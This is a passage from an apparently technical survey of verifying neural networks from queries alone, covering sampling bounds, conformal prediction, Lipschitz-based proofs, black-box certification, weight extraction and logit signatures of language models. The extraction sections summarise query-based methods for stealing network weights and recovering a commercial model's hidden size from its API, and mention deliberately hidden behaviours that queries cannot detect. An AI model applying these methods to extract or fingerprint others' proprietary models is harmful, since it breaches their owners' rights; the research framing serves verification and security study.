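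The rate of violations around an image and the distance to the nearest one can rank two classifiers differently, because one classifier may have its nearest violation further away but many more violations beyond that distance. An attacker looks for the nearest violation, while random noise is more likely to produce a violation in the classifier that has more of them.

### Very rare violations

If a rate of one in a million is still too high, the clean-sample bound needs about three million clean runs. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reach such rates with fewer runs by using adaptive multi-level splitting, an older method for estimating the probability of rare events. It needs a score for how close each input comes to a violation, such as the output minus the limit. One version goes like this:

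1. Run a batch of random inputs and keep the tenth with the highest scores.
2. Copy the survivors until the batch is full again.
3. Move each copy around at random, but reject any move that takes its score below that of the worst survivor.
4. Repeat until the survivors violate the property.

Each round narrows the search to a tenth of what was left, so six rounds reach events with a probability of one in a million. If the property has no violations, the procedure would never end, so Webb and colleagues stop it and report zero once the estimate falls below a chosen threshold.

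The copies aren't independent draws, so the 3/n bound doesn't apply to them, and a result of zero is an estimate without a fixed error rate. The method also relies on scores that rise gradually towards the violation. It would make no progress on the spike network, where 99.9% of inputs produce an output of exactly 0 and none of them scores better than its neighbours.

### Fitting the limit to the sample

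Scenario optimisation derives the limit from the sample, whereas so far the limit has been chosen in advance. The verifier picks a family of sets with a few adjustable numbers, such as discs with a fixed centre and an adjustable radius, and finds the smallest one that contains every sampled output. The theory bounds the probability that a future output falls outside that set.

Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, built a toolbox around this idea. If the optimisation problem is convex and has d adjustable numbers, the required number of samples is

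N ≥ (1/Δ) × e/(e − 1) × (ln(1/β) + d)

where Δ is the permitted violation rate and 1 − β is the confidence. With one adjustable number, Δ = 0.001 and β = 0.001, this gives 12,510 samples. Each further adjustable number adds about 1,582. The formula is somewhat generous: with a single adjustable number, the solution is just the largest value in the sample, and the clean-sample argument supports the same guarantee with 6,905.

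SAVER can also estimate the whole distribution of outputs, using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits how much the observed frequencies can differ from the true ones. This takes 3,800,452 samples for an error of at most 0.001 at the same confidence. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tried both methods on a small network whose inputs follow a Cauchy distribution, where extreme values are common. They started with a disc of radius 20,000 and wanted it to contain 99.9% of outputs. Scenario optimisation reduced the radius to about 16,221, because the disc has to include the most extreme sampled output. The DKW method reduced it to about 767.

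This comparison makes DKW look slightly better than it is. The disc of radius 767 contains 99.9% of the observed outputs, but the true share may be 0.1 percentage points lower, so the guarantee is 99.8%. This allowance for error matters much more in another of the paper's examples, in which a simulated aircraft starts 5 metres off the centreline of a runway and is steered by a network that reads noisy camera images. After 100 metres, it should be within 1 metre of the centreline in at least 90% of runs. Each sample is a complete run of the simulator, and 381 runs took two hours. Neither method could confirm the property. Scenario optimisation gave a wider limit of 2.25 metres, and DKW gave 1.9 metres. But the DKW error was 10 percentage points, so its limit is guaranteed for only 80% of runs. Both results describe the simulator, and they apply to a real aircraft only as far as the simulator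 matches it.

Limits of this kind don't show how far a future output may exceed them. If all the outputs of the spike network were 1,000 times larger, a sample that missed the spike would look the same. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, also bound the size of the error, using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. They then replace the guaranteed ranges for the hidden units in a bound-propagation verifier with tighter ones estimated from samples. This let the verifier certify perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case analysis could, but the result is no longer a proof.

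### Choosing the specification after seeing the data

Choosing a specification after looking at the data can invalidate the guarantee, though it is often convenient. For example, after 1,000 random inputs, the specification "every input is one of these 1,000" holds on the whole sample but fails on practically every later input. Fixing several specifications in advance is safer, but it weakens the guarantee that all of them hold. If each of two claims has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 10%.

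Some families of specifications require no extra samples. For "the output stays below t", a guarantee for a limit at the largest sampled output also covers every higher limit, because a higher limit is easier to meet. For richer families, Blohm uses ε-nets, an idea from computational geometry. Each specification has a violation region, the set of observations that break it. A sample is an ε-net for a family if it contains at least one point from every violation region whose probability is at least ε. If such a sample contains no violation of a specification, that specification's violation rate is below ε. This holds for every member of the family, so the verifier may choose the specification after looking at the data.

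The number of samples needed depends on the family's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points from which the violation regions can pick out every subset. The dimension is 2 if each violation region consists of the points below a threshold on one measurement and above a threshold on another. It is infinite if a violation region can be any finite list of inputs, and then no sample size is enough. Blohm's formula, which doesn't depend on the size of the network, gives about 23,600 samples at VC dimension 2 for a violation rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence.

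This is a form of PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the small rate of violations. PAC learning also works for recordings of a physical system. Given a template such as "the pressure falls below a within b seconds", a program can search for values of a and b that fit every recording. Blohm derives limits on the VC dimension of such templates for systems whose signals don't vary too wildly. They can be used to calculate how many recordings are needed before a specification found this way is likely to hold for future ones.

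For classifiers, *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri et al., 2025) reduces each input to two numbers, the network's confidence in its label and the distance to the nearest input with a different label. One set of sampled inputs then gives a lower bound on that distance for each confidence level, and the bound holds for nearly all inputs classified with at least that confidence. The guarantee is weaker at confidence levels that few inputs reach. If only a tenth of inputs reach a given level, the violation rate among them may be ten times the rate among all inputs.

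The distances have to come from another tool. A complete verifier can compute them exactly, but it needs the network's weights. An attack is faster, but it may miss the nearest differently labelled input. If the distances come from an attack, the guarantee means only that the same attack would rarely find anything closer, and a better attack might find closer inputs more often.

### Conformal prediction

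Conformal prediction tolerates a few extreme results in the sample:

1. Draw m random inputs, the calibration set, and run the system on each.
2. Give each result a score, a single number that is higher for more unusual results. The distance between an output and the average output is one choice.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one with rank ℓ = (m + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the share of misses the verifier will accept. This score is the quantile.
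4. The prediction set consists of all results whose score is no higher than the quantile.

A new result falls inside this set with probability at least 1 − ε, known as the coverage. This is because a new score from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 possible ranks. For example, with 999 calibration inputs and an ε of 1%, the new score is no higher than the 990th smallest calibration score at least 99% of the time. The argument holds for a distribution of any shape, but it fails if the new inputs come from a different distribution than the calibration inputs.

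The 99% is an average over all the calibration sets the verifier might have drawn, and a particular set may give lower coverage. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives a confidence along with the coverage. With 8,000 calibration inputs and the second-highest score as the quantile, coverage is above 99.9% with 99.7% confidence. Coverage falls short only if at most one of the 8,000 scores lies in the top 0.1% of the distribution. The expected number there is eight, and the chance of getting at most one is about 0.3%. If the verifier uses the highest score instead, the same calculation gives the clean-sample bound.

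On the spike network, with the output itself as the score, the 990th of 999 sorted outputs is almost certainly 0. The prediction set then contains only 0, so it covers 99.9% of future outputs, more than the guaranteed 99%, but leaves out every violation. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) shows that if every output in such a set has the property, the probability of a violation is at most ε. Here ε is 1%, and the bound holds.

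### Reachable sets for networks with millions of outputs

Segmentation networks label every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian. A verifier that bounds each output separately and adds up the chances of error soon has nothing left: with 262,144 pixels and a 0.1% chance of error for each, the total is 262, and a probability can't exceed 1. Hashemi and colleagues avoid the addition with a suitable score. They first draw some extra samples to find a typical value c and a typical spread τ for each output. The score of a result y is then its largest relative deviation:

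R = max over k of |y(k) − c(k)| / τ(k)

If R is no higher than the quantile, every output differs from c(k) by at most τ(k) times the quantile. One conformal guarantee therefore bounds all the outputs together in a box.

Boxes are loose because, like interval arithmetic, they don't capture how the outputs vary together. The team's earlier paper, *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, reduces this problem with a surrogate, a small ReLU network trained to approximate the large one. The verifier NNV computes a guaranteed outer bound on the surrogate's reachable set. Conformal prediction then bounds the difference between the two networks' outputs, and the verifier enlarges the set by that amount. If the surrogate approximates the large network poorly, the final set is larger but still valid.

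This works only if the surrogate is small enough for NNV. When Hashemi and colleagues perturbed more pixels, NNV ran out of time or memory, so they replaced the trained surrogate with a "clipping block". The block uses the convex hull of outputs sampled from the large network (the smallest convex set that contains them all) and moves any new output outside the hull to the nearest point in it. The surrogate is now the original network followed by this step. Its outputs always lie in the hull, so they don't have to train or verify a second network. Conformal prediction bounds how far the original outputs can lie from the clipped ones. To reduce the computation needed for clipping, they first compress the outputs to a few main directions of variation.

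They applied these methods to the following networks, always with a confidence of 99.7%:

| Task | Parameters | Output values | Calibration inputs | Coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs in X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| Retinal scans | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 8.3 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
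| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 65.9 million | 2.5 million | 921 | 99% | 3.5 min |

The Cityscapes result uses the plain box, and the others use the clipping block. The number of calibration inputs depends on the coverage and confidence. The size of the network affects only how long each run takes.

A smaller test by Hashemi and colleagues shows how accurate the coverage figures are. It used a network with 60 hidden layers and two outputs, 200,000 calibration inputs, and a limit of 100 misses per million. In a million new runs, 13 outputs fell outside the box and 12 fell outside the set from the clipping block. About 15 misses would be expected, because the quantile was the third-highest calibration score. The limit of 100 is higher because it has to hold for nearly every calibration set.

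On Cityscapes, the box left less than 0.08% of pixels undecided. Two methods based on randomised smoothing, which runs a network on many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label, left between 5% and 39% undecided, depending on the settings. However, the guarantees cover different things. Smoothing covers every perturbation up to a given size, but only for the smoothed network. The box's conformal guarantee is for the original network and covers 99% of perturbations if they are uniformly random.

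An attacker can deliberately choose a perturbation that changes many labels, even if it is so rare under uniform sampling that it never appears among 921 or 8,000 draws. The guarantee can therefore hold while the network is highly vulnerable to that perturbation. Hashemi and colleagues suggest robust conformal prediction as an extension. It covers all distributions within a chosen distance of the one used in the test, so it should help with sensor noise that drifts over time, but it helps much less against an attacker who repeatedly uses one rare perturbation.

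### What high coverage can leave out

For a controlled system, coverage is the share of runs that end inside the estimated set, regardless of how far outside it the others end. Suppose a drone's controller passes an obstacle on the left from 9,999 in 10,000 starting positions. From the rest, it passes on the right, where there is a power line. The endpoints form two separate clusters. With 8,000 random runs, the chance that none goes right is 45%. If exactly one does and it gets the highest score, a quantile threshold at the second-highest score excludes it. The prediction set therefore leaves out the cluster on the right about 81% of the time, and it still has more than 99.9% coverage.

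*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) examines what is needed to rule this out. It measures error by the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point in either the estimated or the true reachable set to the other set. If the true set contains a region with almost no probability, an estimate can miss that region and still cover nearly all the probability, but the Hausdorff distance will be at least as large as the gap between the region and the estimate. For the spike network, the estimate "the output is 0" misses only 0.1% of the probability, but its Hausdorff distance from the true range, 0 to 1, is 1.

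A coverage guarantee implies a small Hausdorff distance only under extra conditions. Liu and colleagues require that the sampling has some minimum density throughout the starting set, that the starting set has no thin spikes or cusps, and that the dynamics can't separate nearby trajectories faster than a known rate L. Each sample then has at least a certain probability of landing in any region of a given size in the reachable set, so a large enough sample will include a point from it. The drone violates the last condition because two almost identical starting positions can lead to opposite sides of the obstacle.

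Even under these conditions, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number n of state variables and with the time T. For a starting set with the volume of a ball of radius R, an error of at most r and a failure probability of at most δ, Liu and colleagues prove that every method based on independent random samples needs at least

N = (e^(LT) × R/r)ⁿ × ln(1/(2δ)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

on some system that meets the conditions. Take R = 1, r = 0.1 and δ = 5%, with dynamics that stretch distances by a factor of at most e ≈ 2.7. The formula then gives about 213 samples for two state variables, 39,000 for four and 1.3 billion for eight. This is a worst case, and a particular system may be much easier.

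In simulations of robot arms, halving the error also took a larger increase in samples when there were more state variables. It took about 12 times as many random samples for an arm with two joints and four state variables, and about 65 times as many for an arm with four joints and eight state variables. Liu and colleagues also tried using the endpoints found so far to choose each new batch of starting states, to push towards the edge of the reachable set. This reduced the factors to about 7 and 23. The proven minimum doesn't apply to samples chosen this way, but the factor still rose steeply with the number of joints.

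## When can queries alone prove that a property always holds?

A clean random sample bounds how often a property fails. To show that it never fails, a verifier with nothing but queries, and no assumption about the network, has to try every input. Suppose it has queried a network with one input at finitely many points from 0 to 1, and every answer was 0. Take any gap between two neighbouring queries, and call its left end a and its width w. The following network returns 0 at all of the queried points and reaches 1 in the middle of the gap:

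s(x) = (2/w)[ReLU(x − a) − 2ReLU(x − a − w/2) + ReLU(x − a − w)]

This is the spike network from the first section, moved and resized (there, a = 0.7 and w = 0.001). It has three ReLU units, so knowing that the network has only three doesn't help the verifier. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because the verifier would have made the same queries to a network that returns 0 everywhere. Random queries don't help either, because n uniformly random queries hit a spike of width w with probability at most n × w, which is negligible if w is small enough.

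*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) uses such a bump to show why some networks are hard to learn from queries. Finding the bump takes a number of queries at least proportional to 1/w. Knowing the function's root-mean-square size wouldn't help, because the bump can get taller as it gets narrower, keeping that size at 1 while the number of queries needed grows without limit.

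A verifier can occasionally try every input. There are about 1.07 billion single-precision numbers from 0 to 1, so it could test every value for a program with one such input, provided the program always gives the same output for the same input. The result would also cover rounding. But two such inputs already have about 10¹⁸ combinations, and there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ greyscale images of 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels.

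### A known limit on the slope

The spike can fit in any gap between queries because nothing limits how steep it is. If the verifier knows a Lipschitz constant L, the limit on slope from the second section, then a query that returns 0 shows that the output is below 0.5 at every point closer than 0.5/L. On an evenly spaced grid, every point lies within half a spacing of some query. If all the answers are 0 and the spacing is below 1/L, the output stays below 0.5 everywhere. For L = 2,000, the spacing must be below 0.0005, which takes about 2,000 queries.

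The 1,001 queries in the first section were spaced 0.001 apart, which is too wide for this. But together with L = 2,000, they prove that g stays below 2. Every x is within 0.0005 of a query that returned 0, so the output can't exceed 2,000 × 0.0005 = 1, which is the exact maximum of the spike network.

A grid with a spacing below 0.0005 would put at least one query inside the spike, where the answer is not 0. When a query returns v, the output is guaranteed to stay below 0.5 only within a distance of (0.5 − v)/L, so the verifier has to add queries wherever the answers are high. If it keeps doing this, it ends with either a proof or a counterexample, unless the maximum is exactly 0.5, in which case it may go on forever.

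With d inputs, the grid needs about 2,000ᵈ queries. That is 4 million for two inputs, 8 billion for three and about 10²⁵⁸⁸ for an image of 784 pixels. Rearranging the queries can't reduce this number. If we measure distance by the largest change in any one input, each answer of 0 rules out a violation only inside a cube of side 1/2,000 around the query. Fewer than 2,000ᵈ of these cubes can't fill the input space, and at any point they leave out, the output could rise above 0.5 with a slope of 2,000 and still be 0 at every query.

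A property that covers only a small neighbourhood can take far fewer queries to prove. With a known L, one query is enough to guarantee a classifier's label within some radius, provided that the classifier returns scores and not just a label. A large lead for the top score does not by itself imply a large radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a known L, gives an example in which an ordinary image classifier's top score led by 10.2, but the lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07. For the same image, a network with L = 1 had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24.

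### Where the limit could come from

A verifier can't learn L from queries alone. The steepest slope between two queried points is only a lower bound on L, and for the spike network and the 1,001 queries, that bound is 0. Somebody who knows more about the network has to supply L.

One way to bound the slope is to cap the weights. Chen and colleagues consider networks with one hidden layer of k units, where each unit's weight vector has length at most R and the output layer only adds or subtracts the units' values. The slope of such a network is at most kR. Written in this form, the spike network has three units with weights of 2,000, 4,000 and 2,000, so kR is 3 × 4,000 = 12,000. This is six times the network's steepest slope, so the grid needs about 12,000 queries instead of 2,000.

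Developers can also build the limit into the network. If no layer stretches distances, the whole network has L = 1, and Brau and colleagues describe many ways to keep every layer within that limit during training. A customer who can only query the network must then trust either the developer or an inspector who has seen the weights. The inspector can check the layers one at a time, which is much simpler than proving a property of the whole network.

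For an ordinary feed-forward network, the inspector can multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants to get a valid L for the whole network. But the product is usually so large that each query guarantees the property only in a tiny region around the queried input. Standard transformers may have no finite L, because the slope of an attention layer grows without limit as its inputs grow.

Underestimating L is worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate produces false proofs. A common way to calculate a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. Brau and colleagues report that a team found exploitable flaws in a well-known certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier declared a digit classifier robust on 98.42% of test images, but attacks then found more counterexamples than could exist if those certificates were correct.

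The verifier can also create a limit through randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies from the previous section. Let p(x) be the probability of a given label when the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the normal distribution function. Then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. This limit depends only on σ, so the verifier doesn't need the network's weights. It must estimate p(x) from samples, however, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

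The guarantee still applies only to the smoothed classifier. For the spike network with σ = 0.1 and the labels "below 0.5" and "not below", noise moves an input at the tip of the spike out of the violating interval about 99.8% of the time. The smoothed classifier therefore outputs "below" at the tip and everywhere within about 0.29 of it, even though g still violates the property at the tip. Smoothing is useful to a verifier if people will run the smoothed classifier instead of g.

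### Classifiers simple enough to check

A limit on slope rules out most of the networks that could have produced a given set of answers. The verifier may instead know that the classifier belongs to some simple class. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies this case, with a third party certifying the classifier. The certifier can draw random inputs from the distribution the classifier will be used on, and can ask for the label of any point.

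Each input x has a set U(x) of perturbed versions. The certifier has to estimate the robust loss, which is the share of inputs that the classifier either mislabels or labels differently from some point in U(x). Ashtiani and colleagues call a class of classifiers certifiable if a single procedure can estimate this loss to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, for every classifier in the class and every distribution. The numbers of inputs and queries may depend only on ε and δ. The certifier can estimate the share from a sample of inputs, but for each sampled input it has to determine whether the classifier gives the same label to all of the infinitely many points in U(x).

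Some classes require very few queries. Consider classifiers that divide the plane along a straight line, and let U(x) be the diamond of points whose horizontal and vertical distances from x add up to at most 1. The certifier queries x and the diamond's four corners. If a corner has a different label from x, it is a counterexample. If all five labels agree, the whole diamond has that label, because a line that leaves all the corners on one side can't cut the diamond. By the formula in the previous section, estimating the robust loss to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 inputs, or about 92,000 queries at five per input.

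If U(x) is a disc instead, the same class is no longer certifiable. A disc has no corners, and a line can always cut off a sliver too thin to contain any queried point. To prove this, Ashtiani and colleagues imagine an opponent who answers the queries without having settled on a line:

1. At the start, the possible lines include some that cut the disc and some that miss it.
2. Each query divides the remaining lines into those that would give one label and those that would give the other. At least one of these groups still contains lines of both sorts, and the opponent gives the answer that keeps such a group.
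3. When the certifier announces a verdict, the opponent picks a remaining line that makes it wrong.

The proof covers only certifiers that choose their queries by a fixed rule. Ashtiani and colleagues leave randomised ones to future work.

The diamond's corners are an example of a witness set, a set of points whose labels determine whether anything in U(x) has a different label from x, for any classifier in the class. Finding one starts with all the pieces of U(x) that some classifier in the class could separate from the rest. If every such piece contains one of finitely many smallest pieces, one query in each smallest piece is enough. The diamond's smallest pieces are its corners, but the disc has infinitely many, one for each point on its edge.

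A finite witness set can still be too large to use. With d inputs, the d-dimensional version of the diamond has 2d corners, or 1,568 for an image of 784 pixels. If the perturbations may change every pixel by up to some amount, U(x) is a cube with 2ᵈ corners, and 2⁷⁸⁴ points are too many to query.

Tolerant certification avoids the problem with the disc by relaxing the question slightly. The certifier may give either answer if the nearest differently labelled point is between 1 and 1 + γ from x, but must be right in all other cases. It can then query the corners of a regular polygon that contains the disc of radius 1 and fits inside the disc of radius 1 + γ. If all the corners have the same label as x, so does everything in the smaller disc. If a corner has a different label, it is a counterexample in the larger disc. The polygon needs 23 corners for γ = 1% and 223 for γ = 0.01%. Engineers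 rarely care whether a safety margin is 1 or 1.01, so this relaxation seems acceptable.

Tolerance doesn't help if the violation can be a single point. Ashtiani and colleagues give the example of classifiers that label one point in the plane 1 and everything else 0. This class has VC dimension 1, so by the standards of the previous section a modest sample gives a good statistical guarantee. But no finite number of queries can establish that the point labeled 1 is outside a given disc. ReLU networks with three or more units have the same problem unless their slopes are limited, because they can form arbitrarily narrow spikes anywhere.

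In this theory, a failed attack also counts as proof that U(x) contains no differently labelled point if the attack is guaranteed to find such a point whenever one exists, for every classifier in the class. If the attack also chooses all its queries in advance, those queries form a witness set. The attacks people use on neural networks have no such guarantee, so their failure does not prove that no such point exists.

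### Rebuilding the network from its outputs

A more ambitious plan is to use queries to build a copy of the network and then apply the white-box methods from the second section to the copy. Whether this works depends on how much the outputs reveal about the weights.

Queries can't reveal everything about a network. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Scalar Probes* that two changes to a ReLU network leave its function exactly the same: reordering the units within a layer, and multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, 2000 × ReLU(x − 0.7) equals ReLU(2000x − 1400).

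Some networks have further ambiguities. The spike network can also be written as

g(x) = 2000[ReLU(0.7 − x) − 2ReLU(0.7005 − x) + ReLU(0.701 − x)]

In this version, all three units are on at x = 0 and off at x = 0.9, the reverse of the original. Both versions give the same output for every input, so no set of queries can distinguish them.

Mathematicians have studied such ambiguities since the early 1990s. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) settled much of the question for ReLU networks in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*. If a network has at least two inputs and at least two units in every hidden layer, the complete function determines some weight settings, and all settings close to them, up to reordering and rescaling. "Most" in the title refers to architectures, so the theorem doesn't say that nearly all weights are identifiable. They also construct networks with no superfluous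 units whose weights the function still doesn't determine.

This ambiguity does not affect verification, because a property restricts only the outputs, so any weights that compute the right function are sufficient. However, these theorems assume knowledge of the complete function, while a verifier has only finitely many query answers.

The methods for rebuilding a network use its kinks. Between kinks the function is linear, and a few queries are enough to determine it locally. At a kink, a unit switches on or off, and the change in slope reveals that unit's weights up to a common factor. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, prove that this can recover a network with one hidden layer exactly, for every possible input. With d inputs and h hidden units, the number of queries is of the order of

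h × log(1/δ) + h × d

For 784 inputs, 100 units and a δ of one in a billion, this comes to about 81,000 times a constant, compared with 10²⁵⁸⁸ for the grid. A similar result holds for some networks with two hidden layers.

The saving comes from an assumption called δ-regularity. Among other things, it requires that kinks on each searched line are at least δ apart and that no two linear pieces of the function along that line belong to the same straight line. The spike network violates the second condition because it is 0 on both sides of the spike. The algorithm finds kinks by binary search, comparing the function near the left end of a range with the function near the midpoint. If they match, it discards the left half. When the algorithm searches from 0 to 1, the spike network looks the same near 0, 0.5 and 0.75, so the search discards everything up to 0.75, including the spike.

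Daniely and Granot consider the assumption mild, because tiny random changes to the weights make it true with very high probability. If the first weight in the spike network were 2,000.001 instead of 2,000, the output would no longer return to exactly 0. A query at x = 0.9 would give 0.0002, which shows that there is a kink somewhere to the left. So a spike that leaves no trace requires an exact cancellation, which training is unlikely to produce. But anyone who wants to hide a spike can easily arrange that cancellation, and the answers to queries don't show whether somebody has. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that queries can't efficiently find some deliberately hidden behaviours.

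Chen and colleagues do not assume regularity. Their algorithm works for any network with one hidden layer, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, the number of units and the caps on the weights. But it guarantees only that the copy's average squared error is small when inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. A copy can have a small average error and still miss a spike. For inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, a copy of the spike network that always returns 0 has an average squared error of 1/3,000.

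### What extraction has achieved on trained networks

Attackers have tried these ideas on trained networks, which they want to steal rather than verify. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier results. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries, but their method failed in practice beyond the third layer. A 2024 paper reported success on a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters, but its experiments took the absolute values of the weights as given and recovered only the signs.

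Liu and colleagues fully extracted two networks, each with eight hidden layers of eight units. Extracting a digit classifier with about 6,800 parameters took roughly 300 million queries and under two hours. Extracting a classifier for small colour photographs, with about 25,000 parameters, took more than 900 million queries and about 19 hours. On a third network, with 16 units per layer, the extraction failed at the seventh hidden layer. All three networks are small by the standards of the verification competition.

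For the digit classifier, they recovered 99.7% of the weights that can affect the output. But those weights fully determine the output on only 75% of the input space, where the copy's relative error was at most 0.003%. On the rest, at least one missing weight also affects the output. Each pixel in this input space can take any value from −1,000 to 1,000, so the 75% figure is weak evidence about ordinary pictures of digits.

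More queries may not fill in the missing weights. If a unit's kinks all lie where some unit in the previous layer is off, the weight between them never shows up at a kink. Liu and colleagues call such weights unreachable, though they may still affect the output where both units are on. In a test on the digit classifier where they took the earlier layers as known, doubling the number of kinks increased the share of the input space from 74.1% to 74.8%.

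These experiments also give the attacker very generous access. The attacker knows the architecture, can submit any input and sees every raw output, which the network computes in 64-bit arithmetic. With less precision, the slopes on the two sides of a kink are harder to measure. Abad and colleagues found that combining all of a network's outputs, rather than using one at a time, gives better estimates, especially in 32-bit arithmetic.

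*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports that even detecting a bend takes many queries if the attacker sees only labels. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) calls its reconstruction of a deep network "assisted" because the reconstruction started from privileged information. For language models, published methods recover far less than a full copy. For example, one recovers the ellipse that a model's outputs lie on.

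### Whether a proof about the copy transfers

A proof about the copy applies to the original if the two agree on every input that the property covers. They can differ slightly if the verifier knows an upper limit on the difference. For example, if their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, a proof that the copy's output stays below 0.49 also proves that the original's output stays below 0.5.

However, "never differ by more than 0.01" is itself a universal claim about a network that the verifier can only query, so spot checks can't establish it, for the same reason they can't establish the original property. Daniely and Granot's theorem establishes exact agreement, but only for a regular network. The result is therefore a conditional proof that the property holds if the network is regular. This may be enough when the developer is trustworthy, or when somebody with access has checked that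 the network is regular.

If the copy is accurate on most inputs but not all, it gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose the copy has the property everywhere, with enough margin to absorb small errors, and is accurate on 75% of inputs. Then the original violates the property on at most 25% of inputs. Making the copy took 300 million queries, but only 1,000 random queries to the original, with no violations found, would have given a much lower limit of 0.3%.

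An imperfect copy is much more useful for finding faults. The verifier can search the copy with white-box methods, which would find even a narrow spike if the copy reproduces it, and then test the suspicious input on the original. If the original also violates the property on that input, that one query proves that the property does not always hold, however inaccurate the copy is elsewhere.

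## What do fixed mathematical patterns reveal about a network?

No published method can rebuild a large language model from its answers, but a verifier can still learn something about one. Because of how the last steps of the computation work, every output satisfies certain equations, called invariants, whatever the prompt. If these equations differ between models, a verifier can also use them as a signature, a measurable pattern that identifies a network.

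### The linear signature

A language model turns a prompt into a hidden vector h of d numbers. The final layer multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to produce the logits ℓ = Wh. The vocabulary has far more tokens than h has numbers. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, 8,192 hidden numbers determine 128,256 logits.

A model with two hidden numbers, c and s, and four tokens shows what follows from this. Let its logits be

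(2c, s, −2c, −s)

The first and third logits always add up to zero, and so do the second and fourth. Four logits that break either equation can't have come from this model. The possible outputs therefore lie in a plane inside a four-dimensional space. In general, a model's possible outputs lie in a subspace with at most d dimensions, so the logits of Llama 3 70B satisfy about 120,000 independent equations.

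Services usually report log-probabilities, not logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the verifier can't recover the original logits. It can recover the logits minus their average by subtracting the average log-probability from each log-probability. For example, the logits (1.2, 0.8, −1.2, −0.8) give log-probabilities of about (−0.64, −1.04, −3.04, −2.64). Their average is −1.84, and subtracting it gives back the original logits because those averaged zero.

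In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used the subspace as a signature. They took an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and measured how well it fitted the subspaces of other checkpoints and similar models. The output fitted only the subspace of the checkpoint that produced it, and did not fit even those of the checkpoints just before and after.

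A verifier can also use the subspace to find the hidden size d, by counting how many outputs are independent. In the four-token model the count stops at two, because any third output is a mixture of two earlier independent ones. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta collected nearly 6,000 outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that the count levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the count.

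A linear signature is easy to fake. Anyone who has collected d independent outputs can mix them in any proportions, and the result satisfies all the equations. For example, a forger who has the outputs (2, 0, −2, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) can add 0.6 times the first to 0.5 times the second to get (1.2, 0.5, −1.2, −0.5). This passes the linear test, but the model can't produce it if its hidden vector has a fixed length.

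### The ellipse signature

In practice the hidden vector does have a fixed length, or very nearly. Almost all current language models normalise their internal values just before the final layer. The common root-mean-square version divides a vector x by √(ε + the average of its squared entries), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If we ignore ε and a constant factor, the result x̂ has length 1, so it lies on a sphere. With two hidden numbers the sphere is a circle, c and s are the cosine and sine of some angle, and c² + s² = 1. The final layer stretches this circle into an ellipse:

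(ℓ₁/2)² + ℓ₂² = 1

| Output | Linear test | Ellipse test |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.8, −1.2, −0.8) | both sums are 0: pass | 0.36 + 0.64 = 1: pass |
| (1.2, 0.5, −1.2, −0.5) | both sums are 0: pass | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61: fail |

Real models usually also multiply each entry of x̂ by a learned number and may add another. With γ and β for these two lists of numbers, the logits are

ℓ = W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β)

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. This turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, which may be off-centre. To test an output, the verifier undoes the steps in reverse order and checks whether the recovered x̂ has length 1. The second output in the table gives a length of √0.61, or about 0.78. Some models use layer normalisation, which first subtracts the average of the entries. That costs the ellipsoid one dimension but otherwise changes little.

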